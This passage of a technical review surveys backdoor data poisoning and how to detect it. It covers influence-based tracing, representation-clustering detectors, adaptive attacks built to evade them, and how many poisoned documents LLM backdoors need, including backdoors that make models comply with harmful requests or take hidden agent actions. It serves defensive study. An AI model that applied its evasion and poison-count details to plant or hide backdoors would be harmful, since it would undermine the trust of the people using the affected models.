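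In the test with zeros, renormalization improved every estimator and raised one estimator's AUPRC 25-fold. Since AUPRC can't exceed 1, that estimator must have started at 0.04 or less, not far above chance. After renormalization, the five highest-ranked images were consistently zeros, and GAS was the best method by a wide margin.

Renormalization also improved the rankings on ordinary data. The researchers removed the highest-ranked training images for a chosen test image, retrained the model and checked how often it misclassified that image. Renormalized rankings caused at least as many errors as the original ones at every removal size they tried. The low-loss penalty therefore seems to make influential groups harder to find in general, not only groups of poisons.

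### Results on published attacks

The researchers then tested GAS on two backdoors and two attacks without triggers, in which poisons cause the model to misclassify one chosen input. They took an input that the attack had caused the model to misclassify, then repeatedly removed the most influential training samples and retrained until the model no longer gave the attacker's answer.

| Attack | Poisons removed | Clean samples removed | Success rate before removal |
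|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% | 0.07% | 99.8% |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% | 0.50% | 90.5% |
| Text attack without a trigger | 99.6% | 0.02% | 97.9% |
| Image attack without a trigger | 65.1% | 0.02% | 77.9% |

The success rate on the investigated input always fell to zero because the procedure continues until it does. The success rate on other triggered inputs is more informative. It fell from 100% to 4.7% for the speech backdoor and from 90.5% to 11.9% for the image backdoor. For the image backdoor, the procedure removed about 131 poisons and 49 clean images, so nearly three-quarters of the removed images were poisons.

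Average AUPRC fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 when the attacker knew the method and tried to evade it, although this test used the image attack without a trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd acknowledge that the method may fail if poisons are too few, make up a large share of the data (such as 10%), or appear no more influential than clean samples. A large share is a problem because the method looks for exceptionally influential samples, and poisons stop being exceptional when there are many of them. Researchers commonly test backdoors at a 10% poison rate, so this limit applies to some standard experiments.

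### The need for a triggered input

These results all depend on having a triggered input to investigate. GAS can't replace self-influence as a way to search the training data alone, because the cosine similarity of a gradient with itself is always 1 and every training sample would receive the same score. Renormalization removes gradient size because it is misleading, but self-influence under TracIn depends only on gradient size.

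Hammoudeh and Lowd partly address this by searching for the triggered input too. Their framework, FIT, calculates the influence of every training sample on each input in a test set. Ordinary inputs tend to have many weak influences and few very strong ones, whereas a triggered input should have unusually many strong ones. FIT separated triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly for both backdoors.

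At least one input in the set must still contain the trigger. A company that stores the inputs to a deployed model might have such an input, particularly after an incident, but someone who inspects a dataset before training usually won't. The search also takes a lot of computation, which grows with the number of training samples multiplied by the number of inputs to check.

### Representations instead of gradients

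Comparing representations is another way to trace a triggered prediction to its poisons. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) tested this in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, using a CIFAR-10 backdoor with a different trigger for each of the ten classes and 50 poisons per trigger. The methods could use only the final model, where the low-loss penalty should be most severe. For each triggered test image, the researchers counted how many of its trigger's 50 poisons were among the 50 highest-ranked training images.

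TracIn, using only the final checkpoint, found 1.0% of the poisons, no better than random selection at 1.1%. A modern version of influence functions found 5.8%. Ranking training images by how similar their representations were to the triggered image's found 98.5%.

Tailor and colleagues' own method, InfoLoss, found all of them. It estimates how much more uncertain a prediction would become if a group of training samples were missing. It uses gradients of the model's output instead of its loss, so the factor that causes the low-loss penalty is absent. Its success is consistent with Hammoudeh and Lowd's explanation but isn't a clean test of it, because InfoLoss also selects samples as a group and differs from the standard methods in other ways.

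Language models show a similar contrast. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisons. A trigger word changed the sentiment of the models' answers in more than 99% of tests. The researchers then used triggered prompts to rank the training examples with six existing gradient-based methods and a normalized variant of TracIn. Poisons made up only 4% to 8% of the 250 highest-ranked examples, compared with 5% of the whole training set. The highest AUPRC was 0.113.

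The paper's own method, RepT, had an AUPRC of 1.000 on all three models, and at least 99.7% of its 250 highest-ranked examples were poisons. It compares the model's internal activations at the end of the prompt, together with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the start of the response. RepT also uses gradients, then, but they describe how the activations should change rather than how billions of weights should.

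The low-loss penalty can't fully explain why the other methods failed. Li and colleagues found that shorter responses tend to have larger gradients, which distorts any score that depends on gradient size. But one of the methods, LESS, uses cosine similarity, which ignores gradient size, and it still scored no higher than 0.113 on the backdoor. It did much better at tracing harmful answers to harmful training examples, with an AUPRC between 0.59 and 0.73. The researchers attribute the backdoor failure to how similar the clean and poisoned examples are. They did not test GAS, which had worked almost perfectly on Hammoudeh and Lowd's text attack with a much smaller language model.

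### Choosing the output to explain

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, a later paper from the same group, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that gradients of the weights can find backdoor poisons in a language model if the researcher chooses the right output to explain. They argue that an influence score is defined only after three choices: which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, what change to make to the training sample, and how the model would respond to that change in training.

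They first tested these choices on a simple model for which they could calculate effects exactly. Ranking the training samples by their effect on the loss gave a different order from ranking them by their effect on the raw score of the correct class. Removing a sample also gave a different ranking from increasing its weight. Two estimators can therefore disagree about which samples are influential even if neither makes approximation errors.

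The next experiment planted a conditional backdoor in Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, using multiple-choice science questions with written explanations. The trigger caused a wrong answer only in certain contexts, and the attack succeeded on 80.9% of the relevant prompts. The training data also contained harmless examples in which the same trigger appeared in other contexts and the answers were correct. A good method should find the poisons without flagging these examples. The table gives averages over three training runs.

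| Method and measured output | AUPRC for poisons | Harmless trigger examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.105 | 10.2% |
| TracIn, loss on the explanation | 0.104 | 11.8% |
| TracIn, loss on the whole response | 0.481 | 2.9% |
| TracIn, raw score of the answer | 0.872 | 0.1% |
| Similarity of representations | 0.492 | 21.2% |

The three TracIn rows used the same model, poisons and estimator and differed only in the measured output, but their AUPRC ranged from chance level to 0.872. Averaging the loss over every word dilutes the signal because the backdoor changes the answer, which is a small part of the response. The raw score may also help because its gradient doesn't shrink when the model is confident, which removes the low-loss penalty for the investigated prompt. TracIn still found most of these poisons even though the penalty for well-fitted training examples remained.

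Representation similarity flagged harmless trigger examples about twice as often as random selection did, and its AUPRC varied widely between training runs. The prompts in these harmless examples contain the same trigger as the poisons, so the model may represent both similarly even though the harmless examples do not teach the wrong answer. In simpler backdoor experiments, where every training example with the trigger is a poison, a method that only recognises the trigger can appear to have identified the cause of the behaviour.

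As a more direct check, Li and colleagues removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest using the raw score of the answer, then retrained the model. The attack success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

The raw score isn't always the best choice. In an experiment with mislabeled CIFAR-10 images, using it instead of the loss raised AUPRC from 0.349 to 0.602 for TracIn but lowered it from 0.535 to 0.421 for an influence-function method. With the science questions, the loss on the explanation was nearly useless for finding examples with wrong answers but better than the answer scores for finding examples with mismatched explanations. A defender therefore needs to know what the backdoor changes and have a prompt that activates it. This is easier when the attack replaces one multiple-choice answer with another than when it alters the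 sentiment of a whole response.

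## Clusters in the model's internal representations

Comparing representations worked well in some of these experiments, but the defender needed a triggered input. A defender who has only the training data can instead take all the images with one label and check whether their representations form one group or two. This approach relies on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean images with the same label form separate groups in the model's representations. The assumption held for most of the attacks researchers tested. Four well-known detectors, spectral signatures, activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE, depend on some version of it.

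### Why poisons and clean samples separate

*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes two likely reasons why poisons cluster apart from clean data. One is that the trigger dominates the representation. A plane with the trigger added still looks like a plane, so to classify it as a bird, the model has to learn a signal for the trigger that outweighs everything else in the picture. Only the poisons produce this signal, which separates them from the real birds.

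Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *Demon in the Variant* that a trigger can be almost enough on its own to produce the attacker's chosen label. They put a small box on 200 images of one kind of traffic sign, 0.5% of the training data, and gave them all the same wrong label. The trained model assigned that label to 54.6% of signs with the box across all classes, even though all the poisons came from one class. When the researchers put the box on random images that were not traffic signs, the model assigned the label to 98.7% of them.

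The other cause is that the trigger offers a shortcut. The model can fit the poisons with the rule "this mark means bird", which doesn't depend on wings or beaks, so it doesn't need to represent marked planes the way it represents birds. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) similarly argue in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that the poisons and the birds get the same label for different reasons. The model has also learned to tell planes from birds but not one kind of bird from another, so the poisons should differ from the birds more than the birds differ among themselves. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the poisons' representations were close to those of their original class.

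These explanations are informal, but they imply that the separation should weaken if the model can't rely on the trigger alone. Tang and colleagues tested such a backdoor, called TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one chosen class. The poisons and clean samples mixed in a two-dimensional view, and the researchers called them almost indistinguishable. Qi and colleagues later trained models on the same kind of attack, applying the usual random alterations to each image. They still saw a clear separation, and SPECTRE found all of the poisons. A plot in which two groups seem to mix is therefore weak evidence that they are the same.

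### The spectral signature score

Tran and colleagues calculate their score separately for each label. They average the representations R(xᵢ) of all the images with that label to get R̄, and subtract this average from each representation. They then find the direction v along which the centred representations vary most, called the top singular direction. The score of image i is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².

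An image's score is its squared distance from the class average, measured along v only. The defender supplies an upper bound on the number of poisons, removes the highest-scoring images from every class, 1.5 times the bound in each, and retrains. With a bound of 150, the defender removes 225 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 2,250 in total, at least 2,100 of them clean.

Suppose each representation is only two numbers, so it is a point on a plane. A class contains 90 clean images centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and 10 poisons, all at (6, 0). The poisons move the class average to (0.6, 0) and raise the horizontal variance to 4.1, compared with 0.9 vertically. The top singular direction is therefore horizontal. Each poison scores (6 − 0.6)², or about 29, while the clean images score 1.4 on average.

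Now suppose that the clean images vary three times as much vertically, perhaps because the birds have very different backgrounds. The vertical variance rises to 8.1, so the top direction is now vertical. Every poison scores 0, while the clean images score 9 on average. The poisons are still six standard deviations from the clean average horizontally, but they score as the most ordinary images in the class because the score now measures only vertical distance.

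The method's guarantee does not cover this second case. It requires the squared distance between the average poison and the average clean sample to be at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisons' share of the class and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction. If poisons are 5% of the class, the averages must be about 11σ apart, and at 1% about 24σ. Because σ depends on the direction with the most variation, a class that varies a lot in some irrelevant way needs a larger gap. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since in the first case it requires a gap of 7.7 but the score works with a gap of 6.

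In Tran and colleagues' experiments, the largest singular value, which measures the spread along the top direction, rose by 35% when marked planes were added to the bird class and by 85% when marked cars were added to the cat class. The second largest rose by only 8% and 16%. The researchers also merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to make the clean images more varied, and the method still removed every poison in all eight attacks on that class.

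Other attacks were harder to find. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that spectral signatures found none of its 100 poisons in most tests and about half in one, even though the detector was given the class to examine. The score is still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses it in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data.

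### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues look for groups in the model's representations instead of a direction. They reduce the representations in each class to ten dimensions, then divide them into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. K-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether one of them is suspicious.

The simplest rule treats a small cluster as suspicious. In the researchers' tests, clean classes usually split fairly evenly, and never more unevenly than 70 to 30, whereas poisoned classes split into one cluster with nearly all the poisons and another with nearly all the clean samples. This is probably the rule that failed in Tamang's test on CIFAR-10, where poisons made up half the class.

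A more reliable rule is to remove a whole cluster, retrain the model and see how it classifies the removed images. This avoids the group masking that keeps memorization scores low, because no poisons remain to teach the model the backdoor. In tests on six classes of digits, the retrained model assigned between 90% and 98% of the images in the poisoned clusters to their original class and at most 1% to their label in the training data. The rule depends on the labels being wrong, so it would miss clean-label poisons.

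The method worked almost perfectly on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but poisons made up at least 10% of the target class in these tests. In CIFAR-10, 150 poisons added to a class of 5,000 would be about 3% of the class. When a group is this small, k-means may get a better fit by splitting the clean images, and the poisons end up in a large cluster that looks clean.

### SCAn

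Tang and colleagues developed SCAn to detect attacks such as TaCT. SCAn treats each representation as the sum of an identity, which is the same for every image in a class, and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that the variation follows the same distribution in every class. The defender estimates this distribution from a small set of clean images, then tests whether each class fits a model with two identities better than a model with one. SCAn flags a class if the evidence for two identities is much stronger than in the other classes.

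SCAn can find overlapping groups because it uses information from other classes. On traffic signs, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5% of clean classes when set to catch 95% of the classes poisoned by TaCT, while SCAn wrongly flagged only 0.15%. SCAn's assumption of shared variation is most plausible for tasks such as face and traffic-sign recognition, although it also worked on CIFAR-10. Clean images equal to 0.3% of the dataset were enough for it to find the poisoned class. Even with 1%, it missed some poisoned classes when an attacker used eight or more triggers, each for a different class.

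### SPECTRE

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem in the second map example. It reports that the direction separating poisons from clean samples often has much less variance than the top direction, so spectral signatures miss it. The method therefore whitens the representations, rescaling them so that the clean samples vary equally in every direction. In the example, this means dividing the vertical coordinate by three. The horizontal direction then has the most variance again, and the poisons stand out.

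However, the defender does not know which samples are clean. Whitening with the variance of the whole class, poisons included, would give both directions in the example a variance of 1, so neither would stand out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this argument for the general case. SPECTRE instead uses robust statistics to estimate how the clean samples vary despite the poisons. It then scores each sample by combining its distance along the top direction with its overall distance from the centre.

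Hayase and colleagues tested how much whitening matters against an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to images. Out of 250 poisons, the method removed 2 without whitening, 105 with ordinary whitening and 248 with robust whitening. Ordinary whitening did better than the worst case suggests, but it still missed more than half of the poisons. Spectral signatures did not weaken this backdoor. The attack success rate was 96.1% before that defense removed examples and 96.8% afterwards, compared with 0.1% after SPECTRE's removals.

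SPECTRE's robust estimate assumes in theory that the clean representations are roughly normally distributed, and the defender must again supply a bound on the number of poisons. The method also keeps only some of the directions in the data, because estimating all of them reliably would take far more images. If it keeps too few, it can discard the one that separates the poisons from the clean data. When it always kept 20 directions, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of poisons on average but none in the worst case. Choosing the number automatically raised these figures to 98.2% and 87.1%.

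### Two attacks designed to avoid separation

When these detectors were new, evading them looked difficult. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controlled only the data to evade activation clustering. Tang and colleagues ran an automated search for a trigger that SCAn would miss, but the search made no progress in 10,000 steps over a month.

Qi and colleagues then showed that an attacker can greatly reduce the separation by manipulating only the training data. They built two adaptive attacks, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, with poisons designed to weaken the trigger's dominance. They compared these attacks with six earlier ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 poisons (0.3% of the training set) for each attack.

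They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the other samples in its own group and b its average distance to the samples in the other group. The sample's silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score is the average over all samples. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, about 0 when the division is random, and negative when samples are mostly closer to the other group. Qi and colleagues used the true list of poisons to define the groups. Chen and colleagues had used the same score for the clusters their algorithm found, which gave values of 0.07 to 0.11 even in clean classes, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

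The table gives the share of poisons that each detector removed, averaged over three training runs.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Dynamic | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Label-consistent | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
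| TaCT | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference between earlier and adaptive attacks is clearest with SPECTRE. This defense removed at least 96% of the poisons from every earlier attack, and the retrained models assigned at most 7.7% of triggered images to the target class. The adaptive attacks still had success rates of 69.0% and 94.8% after SPECTRE was applied.

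The other detectors are less informative because they also missed many poisons that were clearly separate. Activation clustering found none of the poisons from ISSBA or the Blended attack, although SPECTRE found nearly all of them. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number of Blended poisons to 300, activation clustering found 85.3% and SCAn found 94.7%. Both had failed on 150 poisons because they were not sensitive enough to detect the separation.

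### Limits of the adaptive attacks

Making Adaptive-Blend harder to detect lowered its success rate to 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary Blended attack. Adaptive-Patch succeeded on 97.5% of triggered images. Both attacks became much easier to detect as the number of poisons grew to 1,000. Qi and colleagues explain that, with so many examples, the model inevitably learns a strong signal for the trigger.

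Memorization scores should show the opposite trend, because group masking gets stronger as poisons are added. Poisons that look ordinary under one score may therefore stand out under the other, and an attacker can't evade both scores just by changing the number of poisons.

Qi and colleagues gave a simple classifier the true list of poisons and had it find the flat boundary that best separated them from the clean samples. Even with 150 poisons, the two groups had different distributions, though they were much closer together than in earlier attacks. Using the true list to fit the boundary can exaggerate the difference, and no defender has such a list. Still, the researchers do not claim that the groups are indistinguishable, and they leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could make them so.

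The weakest-looking results in the table also suggest that the scores of poisons and clean samples had slightly different distributions. Spectral signatures removed 4.5% of the clean images in both adaptive attacks, so picking images at random would have found about 4.5% of the poisons. The defense found 13.3% and 10.0%, which is two to three times as many but still too few to be useful for cleaning the data.

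The difference was larger in VGG-16, a common image classifier. Spectral signatures, the older method, removed 59.3% of the Adaptive-Blend poisons and 53.3% of the Adaptive-Patch poisons, along with about 4% of the clean images. SPECTRE, usually the stronger detector, removed none of the poisons. In a third network, MobileNet-V2, spectral signatures did no better than chance. Whether these poisons score as ordinary thus depends on the combination of network and detector.

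On a traffic-sign dataset, SPECTRE removed none of the adaptive poisons, but it also removed none from three of the four earlier attacks that Qi and colleagues tried, so its failure there can't be attributed to the adaptive design. The CIFAR-10 comparison is stronger evidence because SPECTRE worked on all six earlier attacks.

### Later measurements of the same attacks

In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) repeated the two adaptive attacks with a larger network. On CIFAR-10, again with 0.3% of the data poisoned, the silhouette scores were 0.15 for Adaptive-Blend and 0.05 for Adaptive-Patch, compared with 0.28 for the Blended attack and 0.36 for BadNets. The general pattern matches the earlier results, but the exact values can't be compared because the researchers calculated these scores on two-dimensional maps of the representations.

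A low silhouette score can be misleading if poisons from different original classes form several small groups, because the score treats them as one scattered group. Tajalli and colleagues therefore introduced a measure that compares each group separately with the clean target class, with higher values meaning more overlap. The measure was 5.2 for Adaptive-Blend and 3.4 for Adaptive-Patch, but only 0.8 for the Blended attack and 0.6 for BadNets. This suggests that the overlap on CIFAR-10 is not just a result of the poisons being scattered.

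The results varied more on other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 81.6% of triggered images, but its silhouette score was 0.31, about twice as high as on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.42 for the ordinary Blended attack. Adaptive-Patch succeeded on less than 3% of triggered images on each of the three other datasets at this poison rate. Its low scores there are weak evidence that it hides its poisons, because a model that has not learned a backdoor would not be expected to represent the poisons differently. The ordinary Blended attack was not designed to lower the silhouette score, but it scored only 0.02 on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs, when 5% of the data was poisoned, and it succeeded 98.9% of the time.

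Tajalli and colleagues also measured how far the representations of triggered test images were from those of clean ones, using a distance that concentrates on the directions in which the two differ most. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.10 for Adaptive-Blend and 1.91 for Adaptive-Patch, about the same as the 2.08 for the ordinary Blended attack. A defender who inspects only the training data can't use this distance, because it describes the inputs that activate the backdoor, whereas the silhouette score describes the poisons in the training set. But it shows that the models represented triggered images very differently from clean ones, even though the poisons that taught them the trigger were hard to tell apart from clean samples.

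## Correctly labelled poisons and very small numbers of poisons

The adaptive attacks avoided separation through a special design. Poisons can also pass some checks because their labels are correct or because there are very few of them, but neither property was enough to evade SPECTRE in the tests by Qi and colleagues.

### What a correct label hides

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) begins with a simple way to catch dirty-label poisons, which are poisons with wrong labels. The researchers trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to compute the loss for each image in a training set where 100 of the 50,000 images were poisons. The loss is high when the classifier gives an image's label a low probability. A random 300 images would include fewer than one poison on average, but the 300 with the highest loss included about 20, and a person who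 looked through them would notice the wrong labels.

Putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class avoids wrong labels, but it doesn't work on its own. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one class exceeded an attack success rate of 50%, even with a quarter of the class's images marked. The model can recognise a marked bird from its wings and beak, so it can classify the image correctly without learning the mark.

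The poisons in a clean-label attack need to be harder to classify than ordinary images of the same class. Turner and colleagues slightly altered images of birds so that a classifier had trouble recognising them but a person would not. The model then relied on the trigger instead.

A correct label hides a poison from a person, but a score may still reveal it. The altered birds are designed to be difficult examples, so a classifier trained on clean images might still give them a high loss. The alteration should also raise the memorization score, which a correct label would otherwise keep low. An inspector who checked the flagged images would find their labels correct and would probably keep the images.

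Clean-label poisons also evade defences that look for a drop in accuracy. When Qi and colleagues tested a clean-label attack with 150 poisons in CIFAR-10, the poisoned networks were 92.1% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.0% for networks trained without poisons. The poisoned networks still classified 93.6% of triggered images as the target class. None of the dirty-label attacks in the same comparison reduced accuracy by more than half a percentage point, so correct labels do not explain why accuracy did not drop.

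*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) explains mathematically why a small number of poisons barely changes accuracy, using a simplified model with two classes and mislabelled poisons. The poisons make one class slightly harder to classify and the other slightly easier, and these effects almost cancel out. The remaining change in accuracy is roughly proportional to the square of the poison rate, so a rate ten times lower changes accuracy about a hundred times less. Defences that rely on a drop in accuracy are therefore least useful against rare poisons.

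### Correctly labeled poisons under the detectors

According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), mislabeled ("dirty-label") poisons are often the easiest for detectors to find. In Qi and colleagues' results, however, Turner and colleagues' correctly labeled poisons were more clearly separated from the clean images than the mislabeled Blended poisons were (silhouette scores of 0.40 and 0.26). SPECTRE removed all of the correctly labeled poisons and only 0.2% of the clean images, and the attack success rate after retraining was 1.6%.

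The attack's design may explain this result. Because the altered images are hard to classify without the trigger, the trigger probably dominates their representations, as it does with mislabeled poisons.

The weaker detectors, activation clustering and SCAn, found an average of 33.3% and 66.7% of the poisons, respectively, over three training runs. These averages suggest that activation clustering found all the poisons in one run and none in the other two, while SCAn found them all in two runs and none in the third. The average attack success rates after retraining, 62.2% and 32.9%, fit this interpretation. A defender who trained only one model could have found all the poisons or none of them.

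Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the poisons, leaving an average of about eight per run. The retrained networks still classified 40.8% of triggered images as the target class. Even a high true positive rate may therefore leave enough poisons for the backdoor to partly work.

*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports very different results for another clean-label attack, which adds a nearly invisible pattern to a few images. Seven existing detectors, including SPECTRE, all failed to detect it. The detector Confusion Training disrupts what the model learns about normal features and relies on the trigger remaining easy to learn. The paper attributes its failure to the trigger's strong overlap with the normal features of the target class, which makes the two hard to separate.

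Both attacks used correct labels, so the labels can't explain why SPECTRE succeeded against one and failed against the other. The trigger's overlap with normal features is a more likely reason, although the two studies also differed in other ways. Pan and colleagues' detector, which trains a model to have a low loss on a small clean set and a high loss on suspicious data, did find these poisons, so they were unusual under at least one measurement.

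Clean-label attacks, whose poisons are correctly labelled, usually need more poisons and, as *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out, still succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022) describes an exception that worked when poisons made up only 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in CIFAR-10.

### Does the rate or the number matter?

The poison rate falls if an attacker plants fewer poisons or if the defender collects more clean data. If a backdoor's success depended on the rate, enough clean data would make any fixed number of poisons harmless.

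Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model normally received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. To vary the amount of data separately from model size, they also trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination three times.

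The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100.

The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about equally well despite this roughly 20-fold drop. It also appeared at a similar stage of training across model sizes, when the models had seen similar numbers of poisons but very different amounts of clean text.

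Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in smaller experiments. One backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisons the model had seen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. For a given number of poisons, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

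The main experiment tested a very simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues note that more complex behaviours may need more data, and they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether small numbers of poisons look ordinary, because each poisoned document contained hundreds of random tokens, which a simple check of how predictable the text is would probably flag.

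### Later tests with other behaviours

*TARE* (2026) reproduced the main result in a model with 410 million parameters. The attack success rate levelled off at 250 documents, and adding more did not increase the trigger's effect on the model's predictions. The same kind of saturation makes individual poisons redundant in image classifiers.

Other backdoors need more poisons. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran 161 fine-tuning experiments with a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a hidden action. They also found that the number of poisons mattered more than their share of the data, but no model learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisons.

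Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a similar backdoor in a model with 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4% of prompts after post-training. With 200 times as many documents, or 0.1% of the training data, this rose to 20%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an intermediate poisoning rate gave only 0.8%, so the exact values are uncertain.

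The weak result at 2,500 documents could be due to the more complex behaviour, the post-training, or both. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) provides some evidence that post-training matters. Its poisons had no trigger and made language models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers, about 40% of this effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. But Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better in larger models, so it's unclear how model size affects survival.

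*ToxScreen* (2026) found no consistent pattern across behaviours and model sizes. A backdoor that caused misclassification worked almost every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Another backdoor changed the sentiment of answers in models with 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. The figure of 250 documents therefore can't be treated as a general threshold for backdoors.

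### Backdoors from a single poison

In theory, an attacker with fewer poisons needs a stronger trigger. Seddik and Seddik calculate that reducing the poison rate by a factor of 100 requires a trigger ten times as strong in a linear model. In a model that learns its own features, as modern neural networks do, the trigger has to be only about three times as strong. In their experiments with image classifiers, networks that learned features also needed a weaker trigger at every poison rate.

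This helps explain why small poison rates can work, but it doesn't fully explain why the number of poisons needed stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The formula depends on the rate, so with the same number of poisons, 20 times as much clean data should require a trigger about twice as strong. Souly and colleagues' attack worked at every size without a stronger trigger. Their larger models may have learned more from each poison, which the formula doesn't include.

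*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poison can be enough to backdoor some models. Earlier proofs for one poison required an attacker who knew the exact training data or its distribution. In this proof, the attacker knows only general facts, such as the number of training samples, the maximum size of an input, the type of model and the training method.

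For a linear classifier, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the trained model gives the attacker's answer on every triggered input. A second version covers ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, under more restrictive conditions. The layers must be wide enough and have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add to each layer's calculations. Training must keep the weights fairly close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how sharply the network's output can change near the poison.

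The theory also bounds the harm to normal performance, measured by statistical risk, which is how far a model's predictions are from the best possible ones. With n training samples, the poisoned model's risk on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/n) times its risk on data that include the poison. For 50,000 samples, this factor is 1.00002. If the poison also lies in a direction that the clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always black, a linear model's predictions on clean data don't change at all.

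Peinemann and colleagues say they did not study whether a detector would find the poison. The theorem can require a poison about ten times as large as any clean sample, measured by the length of its input vector, which a simple check of input size would catch. Smaller poisons also worked in practice, and in three of the seven datasets, including CIFAR-10, the poison was no larger than the largest clean sample. But the trigger the researchers added to CIFAR-10 test images was about four times that size, so it was not a faint mark.

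A lone poison has no other poisons to mask it, but a clean model may still happen to give it the attacker's label, especially when there are only two classes, as in the theorem. Its memorization score would then be low, even though its exact influence on triggered predictions would be large.

### How fewer poisons affect detection

Small groups of poisons are harder to find with cluster statistics. In the earlier example of representations on a plane, 10 poisons in a class of 100 were six standard deviations from the centre of the clean images. Spectral signatures would find them unless the clean images varied more than twice as much vertically as horizontally. If poisons at the same distance made up 1% of the class, they would be hidden if the clean images varied just 17% more vertically than horizontally. Each poison would be just as unusual, but together they would add much less to the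 overall variation in the class.

Memorization scores should instead rise as group masking weakens. Qi and colleagues' tests of the dirty-label Blended attack allow a rough comparison. The last column below uses the earlier estimate of 1 minus the attack success rate before removal.

| Poisons in CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | Poisons removed by SPECTRE | Success rate after removal | Implied average memorization score |
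|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69.7% | 84.0% | 8.7% | 0.30 |
| 100 | 81.4% | 97.0% | 5.3% | 0.19 |
| 150 | 89.0% | 96.4% | 5.7% | 0.11 |

When only 50 images, 0.1% of the training set, were poisoned, SPECTRE removed 42 of them. Using fewer poisons made detection somewhat less complete but also weakened the attack. The implied memorization score of 0.30 is about five times the average expected for clean CIFAR-10 images, so by that measure these poisons should look less ordinary than larger groups of poisons.

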